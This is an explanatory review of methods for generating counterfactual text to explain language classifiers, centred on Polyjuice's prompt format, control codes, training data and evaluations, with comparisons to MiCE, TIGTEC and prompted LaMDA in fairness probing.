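# Generating realistic counterfactual text to explain language classifiers: Polyjuice, MiCE, CREST and prompted models

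## What counterfactual text is and how it is judged

A counterfactual text is an altered version of an input text that shows how the label, or a model's prediction, would change if the text were different. Researchers use counterfactuals mainly to study classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. To investigate why a classifier labelled a review positive, a researcher can change a few words, run the classifier again and compare the two predictions. The classifier being studied is called the explained model. Researchers also use counterfactuals as training data and test cases, and each use calls for different texts and measures of quality.

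*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the sentence "It is great for kids", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. Adding one word gives "It is not great for kids", and the prediction correctly changes to negative. But the prediction stays positive for "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids", which a reader would take as negative. In this example, the classifier handles "not" correctly but misses other ways of reversing the meaning. Keeping only the rewrites that change the prediction would leave out both errors.

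### Three aims that share a name

Researchers use "counterfactual" for texts that serve three different aims. The first is to change the true label, the class that a competent reader would assign. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without using a classifier. The second aim is to change the explained model's prediction. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, edit a text until a fixed classifier switches to a chosen class. The third aim, that of Wu and colleagues, is to produce varied rewrites, whatever their effect on the label or the prediction, so that users can later pick the ones that suit their purpose.

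A rewrite can succeed under one of these aims and fail under another. "It is great for no one" changes the true label, so it would make a good training example, but a method that searches for changed predictions would reject it because the classifier's prediction stays the same. It may also be the most useful sentence in a varied pool of rewrites.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, define a counterfactual more narrowly, requiring its true label to differ from the original's. They also argue that counterfactuals people write without using a model cannot explain one. This second claim is slightly too strong, since anyone can later run a classifier on these texts and compare its predictions, although the edits aren't aimed at the words that classifier relies on.

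### The standard formula

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, reviewed 66 studies and state the task as an optimization problem. Let x be the original text, f the explained model, y = f(x) its prediction, and y′ some other class. The counterfactual c is the solution of:

minimize dist(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′

Here dist is any measure of how much the text has changed. The solution is the text nearest to the original among all those the model assigns to class y′. Nearness matters because a user can learn little from a changed prediction if half the words have changed too.

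When there are more than two classes, the explanation depends on which y′ is chosen. Ross and colleagues give the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" explains why the answer is not "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper".

The formula covers only one of the three aims, changing the explained model's prediction. To cover a change of true label, f would have to stand for a human reader, and a program cannot consult a person thousands of times. A varied pool does not fit the formula because the solution is a single nearest text and the constraint excludes every rewrite that leaves the prediction unchanged. The formula also has no term for fluency, so a garbled string of words qualifies if the model assigns it to y′. Researchers add requirements such as fluency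 separately.

Some methods replace the strict constraint with a penalty and minimize dist(x, c) + λ · ℓ(f(c), y′), where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the target class. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. A large λ favours texts that the model assigns confidently to y′, even if they need heavier editing.

Adversarial examples satisfy the same formula. They are altered inputs that change the model's prediction while the true label stays the same, usually because the new text is a paraphrase. Madsen and colleagues show the difference with invented variations on a line from a film review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Changing "best" to "finest" and "unpredictable" to "unforeseeable" leaves the praise intact, so if the prediction turns negative, the result is an adversarial example. Changing "best" to "worst" and "most" to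 "least" reverses the opinion and produces a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues likewise hold that a counterfactual should ideally change both the human judgement and the model's prediction. Only a reader's judgement separates the two cases, so a generator judged only by changed predictions may be producing adversarial examples without its developers noticing.

### The tasks and tools

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. Sentiment analysis sorts a text by the opinion it expresses, and its usual datasets are IMDb (long film reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences).

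Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither is true. In an example from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise describes students inside a lecture hall, so the hypothesis "Students are indoors" is an entailment. An editor turns it into a contradiction by changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field". The standard dataset for NLI is SNLI.

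Duplicate-question detection asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues use the pair "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", which their classifier labels as duplicates. The examples come from QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora.

The generators use language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A left-to-right language model such as GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and writes by choosing one token after another. It normally ignores any text after the point where it is writing. Mask-filling models fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. RoBERTa fills each gap with a single token, while T5 can fill a gap with several. Given "There is a … moment" and a negative target, a mask-filling model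 might supply "terrible" or "dismal". Without information about the target, it might supply "wonderful" instead, and much of the work on generation deals with this problem.

Feature attribution gives each token a score that estimates its influence on a prediction. There are several ways to compute the scores:

- Gradient methods calculate how much the output would move under a tiny change to each token's numerical representation.
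- LIME hides some of the words, records how the prediction responds, and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the scores.
- SHAP uses Shapley values, a device from game theory that averages a token's contribution over all combinations of the other tokens. A text of T tokens has 2^T combinations, which is 32 for five tokens and over a million for twenty, so practical versions approximate the average.

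Madsen and colleagues report little consensus on whether attribution scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drives the prediction. Ross and colleagues object that highlighting a word does not show which replacement would change the prediction. For example, a high score on "great" does not show that replacing it with "scary" would leave the prediction positive. Even so, several generators use attribution scores to decide which words to change.

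### Measuring a counterfactual

Researchers first want to know whether the rewrite reached its target. Wang and colleagues define validity over N counterfactuals as:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(cᵢ) = yᵢ′]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the judge f̂ assigns the counterfactual cᵢ to its target class, and 0 otherwise. If f̂ is the explained model, the formula gives the flip rate, which is the share of inputs for which the counterfactual changes that model's prediction. If people or a separate judge classifier supply the labels, it gives label validity, the share of counterfactuals that carry the intended label. In the studies that Wang and colleagues tabulate, the judge is either a person or one of about a dozen models, all under the heading of validity, so a figure of 95% can mean quite different things in two papers. A judge classifier is cheaper than a panel of readers, but it also makes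 mistakes.

Closeness is how little of the original text has changed. The usual measure is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Ross and colleagues divide it by the number of words in the original. "It is great for kids" has five words and adding "not" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/5 = 0.2.

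| Rewrite | Word edits | Distance | Reader's label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not great for kids | one insertion | 1/5 = 0.2 | negative | negative |
| It is scary for kids | one substitution | 1/5 = 0.2 | negative | positive |
| It is great for no one | one substitution, one insertion | 2/5 = 0.4 | negative | positive |

All three rewrites have the intended negative label, but only one changes the classifier's prediction. A generator that produced them would score perfectly on label validity but poorly on flip rate.

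Edit distance doesn't measure changes in meaning. Swapping "great" for "wonderful" also gives a distance of 0.2, even though it barely changes the meaning. The score also depends on length, so adding one word to a 200-word review gives a distance of only 0.005. Ross and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but a rewrite much longer than its original can exceed 1. Some researchers, including Wu and colleagues, also count the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's.

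Fluency is how natural the text is. It matters for explanation because a classifier may respond unpredictably to text unlike anything in its domain, and Ross and colleagues want to rule that out as the cause of a changed prediction. The direct method is to ask people: Wu and colleagues had crowd workers rate whether sentences were "likely written by native speakers". The common automatic measure is perplexity, which a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 supplies:

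perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text, but this is only a rough measure of quality because an unusual but correct phrase also raises the score. Ross and colleagues instead use a mask-filling model. They hide each token in turn, average the model's error in recovering it, and divide the average for the edited text by that for the original. A ratio near 1 means the edited text is about as natural as the original.

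Diversity is how much the counterfactuals for the same input differ from each other. It is usually measured with self-BLEU, which averages BLEU scores within the set. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores how many short word sequences two texts share, so a lower self-BLEU means a more diverse set. A set of unrelated sentences would also score low, so self-BLEU means little without a closeness score.

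Wang and colleagues observe that smaller edits typically lower the flip rate, and that no method is likely to do best on every one of these measures. They also warn that many generators discard their worst outputs before evaluation, which makes comparisons with unfiltered methods unfair.

### Why researchers automated the writing

People wrote the early counterfactuals. Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them three instructions for each film review: make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. For natural language inference, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and three other workers checked every pair. In the film reviews, some workers put quotation marks around words of praise to suggest sarcasm, some changed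 a world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be" fantastic, and some raised a rating from 3 stars to 8.

In pilot studies this took about five minutes per review and four minutes per inference sentence. Workers earned $0.65 for a revision and $0.15 for a verification, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. It produced 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised sentence pairs, far fewer than the half a million pairs in SNLI's training set.

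Wu and colleagues cite a lower figure for inference, about two minutes per counterfactual before quality checks, but labelling is still much faster than writing. Their own workers took a median of 10 seconds to label a machine-written counterfactual, or about 36 seconds after the researchers removed careless annotators and clumsy sentences.

People also miss whole kinds of change. Wu and colleagues suggest that an annotator may well write "not great" and never think of "no one". This is only an illustration, as they don't count such omissions, but figures from Kaushik and colleagues support it. When two workers revised the same review, both had edited only 25.5% of the positions that either had edited. The overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse the label of a long review, and one worker's rewrite shows only one of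 them.

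## How Polyjuice generates varied rewrites of a sentence

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice to produce rewrites that people tend to miss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences. Given one sentence, the model writes a set of altered versions. *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of an expert who wants to teach a classifier that negation reverses sentiment. The expert may rewrite "is" as "is not" but miss "could have been", which also turns praise into a complaint.

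### Generating first and selecting later

Polyjuice generates rewrites without access to the model being explained or information about its task. It treats "It is great for kids" the same way whether the user is studying a sentiment classifier or a duplicate-question detector. The user selects from the results afterwards, so the condition f(c) = y′ in the standard formula becomes an optional filter.

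This design keeps rewrites that leave the prediction unchanged, and the same generator works with many classifiers without retraining. Wu and colleagues also expect Polyjuice to be less likely to repeat patterns already in a task's dataset, because they did not tune it to the texts of any one task.

The drawback is that Polyjuice may rewrite a sentence a dozen times without changing the classifier's prediction. Madsen and colleagues call it primarily a generator of counterfactual datasets, and think its output explains a model only after someone filters it using that model's predictions.

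Besides closeness, fluency and diversity, Wu and colleagues wanted users to control what kind of change the model makes and where in the sentence it makes it. The prompt format provides this control.

### The prompt, piece by piece

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. To make it write counterfactuals, Wu and colleagues put every training pair into one fixed format, so that the model learned to continue in that format. Take the original "It is great for kids" and the rewrite "It is not great for children". The training text consists of these pieces, in order:

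1. The original sentence, "It is great for kids."
2. A special token that marks the end of the original and the start of the perturbation, the authors' word for an alteration.
3. The control code, a word that names the kind of change. Here it is "negation".
4. The rewrite with its changed parts cut out, "It is [BLANK] great for [BLANK]", followed by a separator.
5. The missing words in order, each closed by an [ANSWER] token: "not [ANSWER] children [ANSWER]".

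A short program then puts the answers back into the blanks to give the finished sentence.

This order works around the fact that left-to-right models can't use later text. When Polyjuice generates its first answer, its context already contains the whole blanked sentence, including the words to the right of each blank. The context also contains the original sentence, so the model has access to the word that the second blank replaced, "kids".

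The format also lets the user decide how much to leave to the model, because GPT-2 can take over at any point in the prompt:

- If the user supplies only the original sentence, Polyjuice writes the control code, chooses where the blanks go and fills them.
- If the user adds a control code, Polyjuice chooses the blanks and fills them.
- If the user adds both a code and a blanked sentence, Polyjuice only fills the blanks.

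The released software works the same way. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows one call that takes only the text and another that adds the code "negation" and the blanked sentence "It is [BLANK] for kids."

### The eight control codes

The codes describe changes in wording and grammar. The table applies each of them to the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman".

| Code | What changes | Example |
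|---|---|---|
| negation | a negation appears or disappears | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
| quantifier | a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| shuffle | phrases or entities move or swap places | A woman is embraced by the dog |
| lexical | one word or noun phrase, keeping its part of speech | A dog is attacked by the woman |
| resemantic | a short phrase, keeping the rest of the grammatical tree | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
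| insert | new words appear | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| delete | words disappear | A dog is embraced |
| restructure | the grammatical structure itself, such as passive to active | A dog is hugging the woman |

None of the codes refers to a label. Changing "embraced" to "attacked" or to "hugged" is a lexical change, but only the first alters what happened to the dog. Even negation, which reverses the sentiment of "It is great for kids", doesn't change the sentiment of "The film is set in Paris". A user who wants a particular label has to generate several rewrites and check their labels.

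### Training data

Training Polyjuice required examples of every kind of change, and no single dataset had them all, so Wu and colleagues combined six existing collections of sentence pairs and added pairs they found in ordinary datasets. The counts below are rounded sums of their figures for each code.

| Source | What the pairs are | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactually augmented data | film reviews that crowd workers revised to reverse the sentiment, split into sentences | 19,900 |
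| Contrast sets | test examples that the creators of ten datasets edited by hand to change the correct label | 6,100 |
| HANS | premises and hypotheses built from templates that often mislead inference models | 10,000 |
| ParaNMT | paraphrases in many styles | 52,800 |
| PAWS | sentences from Wikipedia that share most of their words, made by swapping words | 53,500 |
| WinoGrande | common-sense puzzles whose two versions differ in a single trigger word | 24,000 |
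| Naturally close pairs | similar sentences from CommonGen, Natural Questions and SQuAD | 20,100 |

The first source is the work of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. Wu and colleagues also looked for naturally close pairs in three datasets that were not built as pairs, keeping sentences whose edit distance was below 60%. They did not look for negations in these datasets, because a program can mistake an accidental resemblance for a negation. For example, "how do I not be" contains a "not" that "how do I recover it" lacks, but neither negates the other.

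Wu and colleagues took at most 10,000 pairs per code from each dataset so that the most common kinds of change would not dominate. The 186,451 pairs are still unevenly distributed, with 44,750 lexical changes but only 9,549 negations and 3,462 changes of quantifier. They argue that the rarer codes need fewer examples because they involve a few specific words, such as "never" or "more than". Another 32,529 pairs are labelled "global", a ninth category that is not on the list of codes the package accepts. These pairs presumably differ too much to fit any of the other eight.

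Wu and colleagues excluded from Polyjuice's training data the QQP question pairs, the IMDb contrast set and the 6,600 counterfactuals that Kaushik's workers had written for SNLI, so that they could use them in later tests. They kept the revised film reviews, so the training data included examples of people reversing a review's sentiment, which was one of the tasks tested later, but no comparable examples from the other two tasks.

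Training took about eight hours on two graphics cards. Each training text had to fit the original, the blanked copy and the answers into at most 120 tokens, so Polyjuice is suited to sentences, and a long film review would not fit.

### Labelling the pairs and cutting the blanks

The source datasets came without control codes, so Wu and colleagues wrote a program to assign them. It compares the two sentences' parts of speech and their dependency trees, which show how the words of a sentence depend on one another. If a negating word appears or disappears, including a word that casts doubt, such as "supposedly", the program records a negation. If some of the words have moved from one place to another, it records a shuffle.

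Many pairs contain more than one change, but the prompt can include only one code. For example, changing "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for children" involves a negation and a lexical change from "kids" to "children". The program picks the change that most alters the meaning of its phrase, which it estimates using SBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this estimate, changing "great" to "not great" alters the meaning more than changing "kids" to "children", so the pair's primary code is negation.

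The program then cuts the blanks, and it does so several times for the same pair:

- It removes only the changed words: "It is [BLANK] great for [BLANK]".
- It removes the grammatical phrases that the changed words belong to, such as the whole of "not great".
- It merges neighbouring changes into one gap: "It is [BLANK]", with the answer "not great for children".
- It removes the entire sentence, leaving a single [BLANK].

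Polyjuice trained on blanks of different sizes, so a user can blank out a single adjective or half the sentence and get a replacement of a suitable length. If it had trained only on the smallest blanks, it would have learned that a blank holds a word or two. Blanking the sentences in several ways turned the 186,451 pairs into 657,144 training prompts, about 3.5 per pair.

### The fluency filter

Some combinations of code and blanks lead Polyjuice to write nonsense. To filter it out, Wu and colleagues score the original and the rewrite with GPT-2. They reject the rewrite if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower, either for the whole sentence or for the part that changed. The filter is lenient, since in natural logarithms a drop of 10 points means that GPT-2 assigns the new text a probability about 22,000 times lower than the old one.

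The filter measures how much less probable each rewrite is than the original, because some sentences are improbable to begin with. A fixed cut-off would discard every rewrite of a sentence about an obscure medical procedure, however well written.

Like perplexity, the filter penalizes unusual phrases even when they are correct. "It is great for beekeepers" is good English, but GPT-2 would probably score it much lower than "It is great for kids". A sentence's log-probability also falls with each added word, so long insertions tend to score worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold would reduce diversity by removing fluent but surprising changes. These may be the rewrites an analyst most wants, since they cover cases nobody thought of testing. The package lets users adjust the threshold. A loose one can work when a person reads every rewrite, but a fully automatic process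 needs a stricter one to keep out nonsense.

### Tests of closeness and diversity

Wu and colleagues first tested the generator without a classifier. They used 300 sentences to compare Polyjuice with three models that they had not trained on counterfactuals. GPT-2 received the first two words of each sentence and continued it up to about the original length. RoBERTa and T5 received the sentence with up to three randomly placed masks, in three arrangements. Polyjuice received blanks in the same places and was run with each of its control codes. For each sentence, the researchers drew five rewrites at random from each model's output. They measured diversity by self-BLEU, and closeness by the edit distance between words and between grammatical trees.

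Untuned GPT-2 and T5 both produced more diverse rewrites than Polyjuice, but these were further from the originals. GPT-2 is given only the first two words of the original, so it writes five unrelated sentences, which score as diverse on self-BLEU.

T5's input includes more of the sentence, but not the masked words. To replace "for kids" in "It is great for kids", T5 generates "idea" and "to meet you", which fit after "great" but are unrelated to the original statement. Polyjuice generates "for any audience" and "for kids yet adults can enjoy". Both still concern who the thing is suitable for, so a reader can tell what has changed and compare the classifier's predictions before and after the change.

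RoBERTa, by contrast, can only swap single tokens, and its sets of rewrites were less diverse than Polyjuice's. Wu and colleagues conclude that Polyjuice balances closeness to the original sentence with diversity.

That conclusion is reasonable for these three rivals, but none of them was designed to write counterfactuals. The researchers wanted to include MiCE and another recent generator, whose code was not yet public. Part of Polyjuice's diversity must also come from using every code in turn, which the other models couldn't do. The test therefore measures the whole system and can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of asking for eight kinds of change.

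### Tests of control and fluency

In a separate test of whether the control codes work, Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 on the same prompts with the codes removed. For each code, they gave both models 300 prompts, took the three most probable rewrites for each prompt, and ran their labelling program on them. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the three rewrites showed the desired kind of change. The success rate of the model without codes measured how often that change appeared by chance.

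The codes raised the success rate by 26 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for negation, from 5% to 47%, and smallest for quantifiers, from 50% to 56%. T5, without training for the task, had a success rate 33% lower on average.

The codes help most with changes that the model would seldom make without them. But even with three attempts, only 47% of requests for a negation succeeded. Some requests were impossible. The prompt "a dog is embraced by a [BLANK]" leaves no suitable place for a negation, and "the movie is good" has no phrases to shuffle. In other cases, a word in the sentence influences the model more than the code does. Given "two dogs are running", the model tends to change "two" whatever the user has asked for. This tendency may also explain why quantifier changes were so common without a code.

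The same program labelled the training data and scored the rewrites in this test. If it mislabels a certain kind of sentence, Polyjuice can learn the error, and the test will count the result as a success. The success rates show that Polyjuice learned the program's categories, but a human check might have given somewhat different figures.

Crowd workers judged 78% of the rewrites of SST-2 sentences, 76% of those from QQP and 86% of those from SNLI to be fluent. They therefore found roughly one rewrite in five unnatural, which matters most in an automatic analysis, where nobody removes such sentences.

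### Limits of the generator

Wu and colleagues list several limits of Polyjuice. The codes are fixed in advance and do not cover every kind of change. For example, no code makes a sentence sarcastic or changes its subject matter. The training pairs also make some changes more likely than others, and in some contexts the model is slightly more likely to produce negative words than positive ones. More than half of the pairs come from ParaNMT and PAWS, which were built for paraphrase research, so the mixture reflects the available data more than an analyst's needs. Wu and colleagues worry that users may accept the output too readily and let these hidden biases steer their analysis.

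Polyjuice also lacks domain knowledge and can miss changes that depend on context. For example, a specialist might know that changing one dose reverses the meaning of a medical note, while the model has only learned which numbers are plausible there. Wu and colleagues suggest combining machine-written rewrites with ones that people write or request for a specific purpose.

Two later papers criticise the work Polyjuice requires of its users. *AutoCAD* (2022), which presents a generator of training data, points out that people must still label Polyjuice's output because Polyjuice does not target any label. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) objects that Polyjuice needs paired sentences for each control code, so users who want a new kind of change must first collect examples of it.

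In *TIGTEC*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) take the second objection further, arguing that Polyjuice does not generalize because counterfactual training data does not exist for every classification problem. This goes too far, because Polyjuice needs pairs for each kind of change, not for each task. It wrote mostly fluent rewrites of QQP questions without having trained on QQP.

Bhan and colleagues tested Polyjuice against their own generator, TIGTEC, which replaces influential words until the prediction changes. They used 1,000 IMDb reviews of at most 100 words and had Polyjuice generate three negations of each. The rewrite closest in meaning to the original changed the classifier's prediction for 60.8% of the reviews, but the success rate was 29.6% when they counted all three. TIGTEC's success rate was between 92.7% and 98.2%, depending on the version.

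Bhan and colleagues blame the missing target label and the fact that Polyjuice writes independently of the classifier. Both explanations are plausible, since a negation in the middle of a review may not change the reviewer's opinion. But they don't explain why the edit distance was over 70% of the review's length, when a negation should take only a word or two. The length of the texts is a more likely cause. The reviews averaged 57 tokens, so an original and its blanked copy would nearly reach the 120-token limit used in Polyjuice's training, even before adding the answers that fill the blanks. The experiment shows that Polyjuice is a poor choice for whole reviews, but it is weaker evidence of how Polyjuice handles single sentences.

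### Polyjuice in fairness probing

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) at Google tried Polyjuice on a task its developers had not planned for. They wanted to know whether a toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely a comment is to offend, gives higher scores to harmless comments that mention a religion or a sexual orientation. They needed pairs of comments that differ only in whether they mention the group, so each rewrite had to remove every reference to it while keeping the meaning and the correct label as far as possible.

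Researchers took 200 harmless online comments that referred to Islam and rewrote them in four ways. The simplest method deleted words that appeared on a list of Islam-related terms. The second replaced those words with Christian counterparts, and the third used Polyjuice. For the fourth, the researchers gave the large language model LaMDA a few example rewrites and the instruction "make this not about Muslims".

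Fryer and colleagues generated 16 rewrites of each comment with Polyjuice. For eight, they let the model choose what to change, and for the other eight, they replaced the listed words with [BLANK]. They filtered out rewrites that strayed too far from the original or still seemed to mention Islam, then ranked the rest by similarity to pick the best. They applied the same filter and ranking to LaMDA's output. Three authors then rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a rewrite as usable if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, kept its label and stayed reasonably close in meaning.

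| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | Reference removed | Same label | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Prompted LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |
| Word deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Polyjuice did worst by a wide margin. For 38 comments, none of its rewrites passed the filter, even after repeated attempts, and only 17 of the remaining 162 were usable. Raters found 71.2% of the rewrites fluent, but 84.6% still referred to Islam, which was the main problem. One comment began "Shocking that this article didn't once mention" and then listed "islam", "islamic" and "Muslim". Polyjuice changed "Shocking" to "Waving" and "Muslim" to "islandic", but kept "islam" and "islamic".

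The prompt's design helps explain this failure. A blank marks where the model should make a change, but no control code specifies a change of topic. The prompt also begins with the original sentence, including the unwanted word, and the training pairs taught the model to stay close to that sentence. This closeness gave Polyjuice an advantage over T5, but it is a drawback here. When Polyjuice chose its own blanks, it often changed something unrelated to religion.

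The comparison was somewhat uneven because LaMDA has 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 90 times as many as the largest version of GPT-2. Ranking rewrites by similarity may also have hidden some successes, because a rewrite that keeps the religious word is more similar to the original. In a later experiment, Fryer and colleagues found a plausible rewrite further down the list for about half of LaMDA's failures. They report no such check for Polyjuice, so its true success rate may be higher than 10.5%, though probably not by enough to change the order of the models.

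The success of word substitution also depended partly on the topic. In the later experiment, with a small sample of 20 comments per topic, it produced usable rewrites for 80% of the comments about Islam but only 50% of those about Judaism and 35% of those about transgender people. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes", for example, still raises the subject of gender identity. LaMDA's success rates for the last two topics were almost the same as word substitution's, at 50.5% and 36.4%.

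The choice of generator also affected what the researchers learned about the classifier. On the usable rewrites of the first 200 comments, the average toxicity score (a probability between 0 and 1) fell by 0.17 when they deleted the religious words and by 0.15 with LaMDA's rewrites, but by only 0.08 when they substituted Christian terms. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, an effect that swapping one religion for another would largely hide. They left Polyjuice out of this analysis because it produced too few usable rewrites.

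## Choosing Polyjuice's rewrites to explain and test a model

Polyjuice generates rewrites without using the model being explained. To learn how that model behaves, a researcher runs it on the original text and on every rewrite, and records how much each prediction changes. Polyjuice can produce dozens of rewrites of a single sentence, too many to show a user, so the researcher must also select a few.

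Wu and colleagues choose rewrites differently for each purpose. To explain one prediction, they pick rewrites on which the model's predictions contradict the scores of a feature-attribution method. To find a model's general habits, they group many rewrites by the kind of change. To test its accuracy, they keep the rewrites that crowd workers label differently from the original.

### Rewrites that contradict the attribution scores

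Take the two QQP questions about helping a friend with depression, which the classifier labels as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. In the second question, "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", SHAP gives "depression" a high score of 0.276 and "friend" a low one. Someone reading these scores would expect the prediction to depend on "depression" and hardly at all on "friend". The classifier's predictions on three of Polyjuice's rewrites tell a different story:

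| Change to the second question | SHAP score of the changed words | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "friend" to "woman" | low | changes to "not duplicate" |
| "in depression" to "suicidal" | high | stays "duplicate" |
| "help" to "find" | low | stays "duplicate" |

The results for "woman" and "suicidal" contradict the scores. The result for "find" agrees with the low score of "help", but it also shows that the classifier treats helping a depressed friend and looking for one as the same question, which few readers would guess from a score near zero.

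The scores may still be right. SHAP estimates them by masking words, so a low score for "friend" means that hiding the word makes little difference. Replacing it with "woman" is a different test because it changes who the question is about. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) similarly warns that a positive SHAP score for a numerical feature doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature will raise the prediction. In its user study, 20 crowd workers who saw SHAP scores averaged only 41.4% accuracy (± 6.14 points) on a task that required this kind of reasoning.

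Wu and colleagues therefore propose giving users the scores as a summary, along with a few rewrites that show where the summary is misleading. They draw on social-science research suggesting that people want explanations mainly for behaviour they did not expect.

### The surprise rule

To find surprising rewrites automatically, the rule compares the change that SHAP leads a user to expect with the change that actually occurs. It has six steps:

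1. For each token t in the original text x, take its SHAP score s(t) as the expected change in the prediction.
2. For each rewrite c, calculate the actual change |p(x) − p(c)|, where p is the probability the model gives its prediction.
3. Divide that change equally among the words that the rewrite edited. If it edited two words, each gets a weight w(c) of 1/2. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" edits two words, so "depression" gets half the credit.
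4. Average the results for each token over the n rewrites that edit it, counting the SHAP score as one extra observation:

   D(t) = [s(t) + Σ w(c) · |p(x) − p(c)|] / (n + 1)

5. Calculate the gap D(t) − s(t). Pick the token with the largest positive gap, which matters more than its score suggests, and the token with the largest negative gap, which matters less.
6. For each of these two tokens, pick the most extreme rewrite. For the token that matters more than expected, this is the rewrite with the highest value of |p(x) − p(c)| minus the summed SHAP scores of all the words it changed. For the other token, it is a rewrite that barely moves the prediction although the changed words have high scores.

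For example, suppose three rewrites edit "depression", and their weighted changes are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Then D is (0.276 + 0.07) / 4, or about 0.09, and the gap is about −0.19. Suppose also that "friend" has a score of 0.02 and two one-word rewrites change the probability by 0.90 and 0.10. Then D is (0.02 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.34, and the gap is +0.32. The rule would pick both words.

Counting the SHAP score as an observation reduces the effect of unusual results, especially when a token has few rewrites. For a token with n rewrites, the gap equals n/(n + 1) times the difference between the average weighted change and the SHAP score. The gap is therefore half of that difference with one rewrite and ten elevenths of it with ten.

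Dividing the credit equally is crude, since "in" receives as much as "depression" when "suicidal" replaces both. The rule also ignores the true label, so a surprising prediction is not always a mistake. A question about helping a woman is arguably different from one about helping a friend, so the classifier may have been right to change its prediction for "woman", though its treatment of "find" is harder to defend.

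### A study with 13 graduate students

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanation. In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction and the SHAP scores. Participants could then write up to ten rewrites of their own and see the classifier's prediction for each. They wrote six on average.

After this exploration, participants lost access to the classifier and had to predict its output on six new rewrites, two from each of three sources:

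- Polyjuice rewrites chosen at random.
- Polyjuice rewrites chosen by the surprise rule.
- Rewrites by two other graduate students, who had access to the classifier and tried to write examples that would be surprising given the SHAP scores.

Here a higher error rate is better, because it means a source's rewrites contain information the participants did not already have. The rewrites chosen by the surprise rule had the highest error rate, at 45% ± 6%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, so participants may have done no better than chance even after seeing the scores and querying the classifier themselves.

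The experts' rewrites also had a high error rate, but writing them for 20 original examples took 1.5 to 2 hours. An independent rater judged 85% of them likely to have been written by a native speaker, compared with 95% of the rewrites chosen by the rule. This check of naturalness matters because the model's predictions on nonsense would also have been hard to guess. The rewrites from all three sources were close to their originals, with an edit distance of about 0.2, and those chosen by the rule were the closest.

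The participants' own rewrites help explain their errors. In 84% of these rewrites, the participant changed a word whose SHAP score was in the top 15%, so they learned little about the other words. They also generalized too quickly from the changes they tried. One participant changed "help" to "play with", and the prediction switched to "not duplicate". When the test changed "help" to "find", the participant expected the same result, but the prediction stayed "duplicate".

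### What the error rate measures

The rule selects rewrites that contradict the SHAP scores participants had just seen. Anyone who trusted those scores completely would get most of these rewrites wrong, so part of the high error rate comes from the study's design. The rule finds harder cases than random selection does, and the comparison with the experts shows that it needs little human effort to find them.

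The study does not show that seeing the surprising rewrites improves anyone's understanding. Testing that would have required participants to study some rewrites with the classifier's predictions, then predict its output on new ones. They took the test only once, before seeing the answers. A user might learn that "woman" changes the prediction and still not know how "colleague" would affect it.

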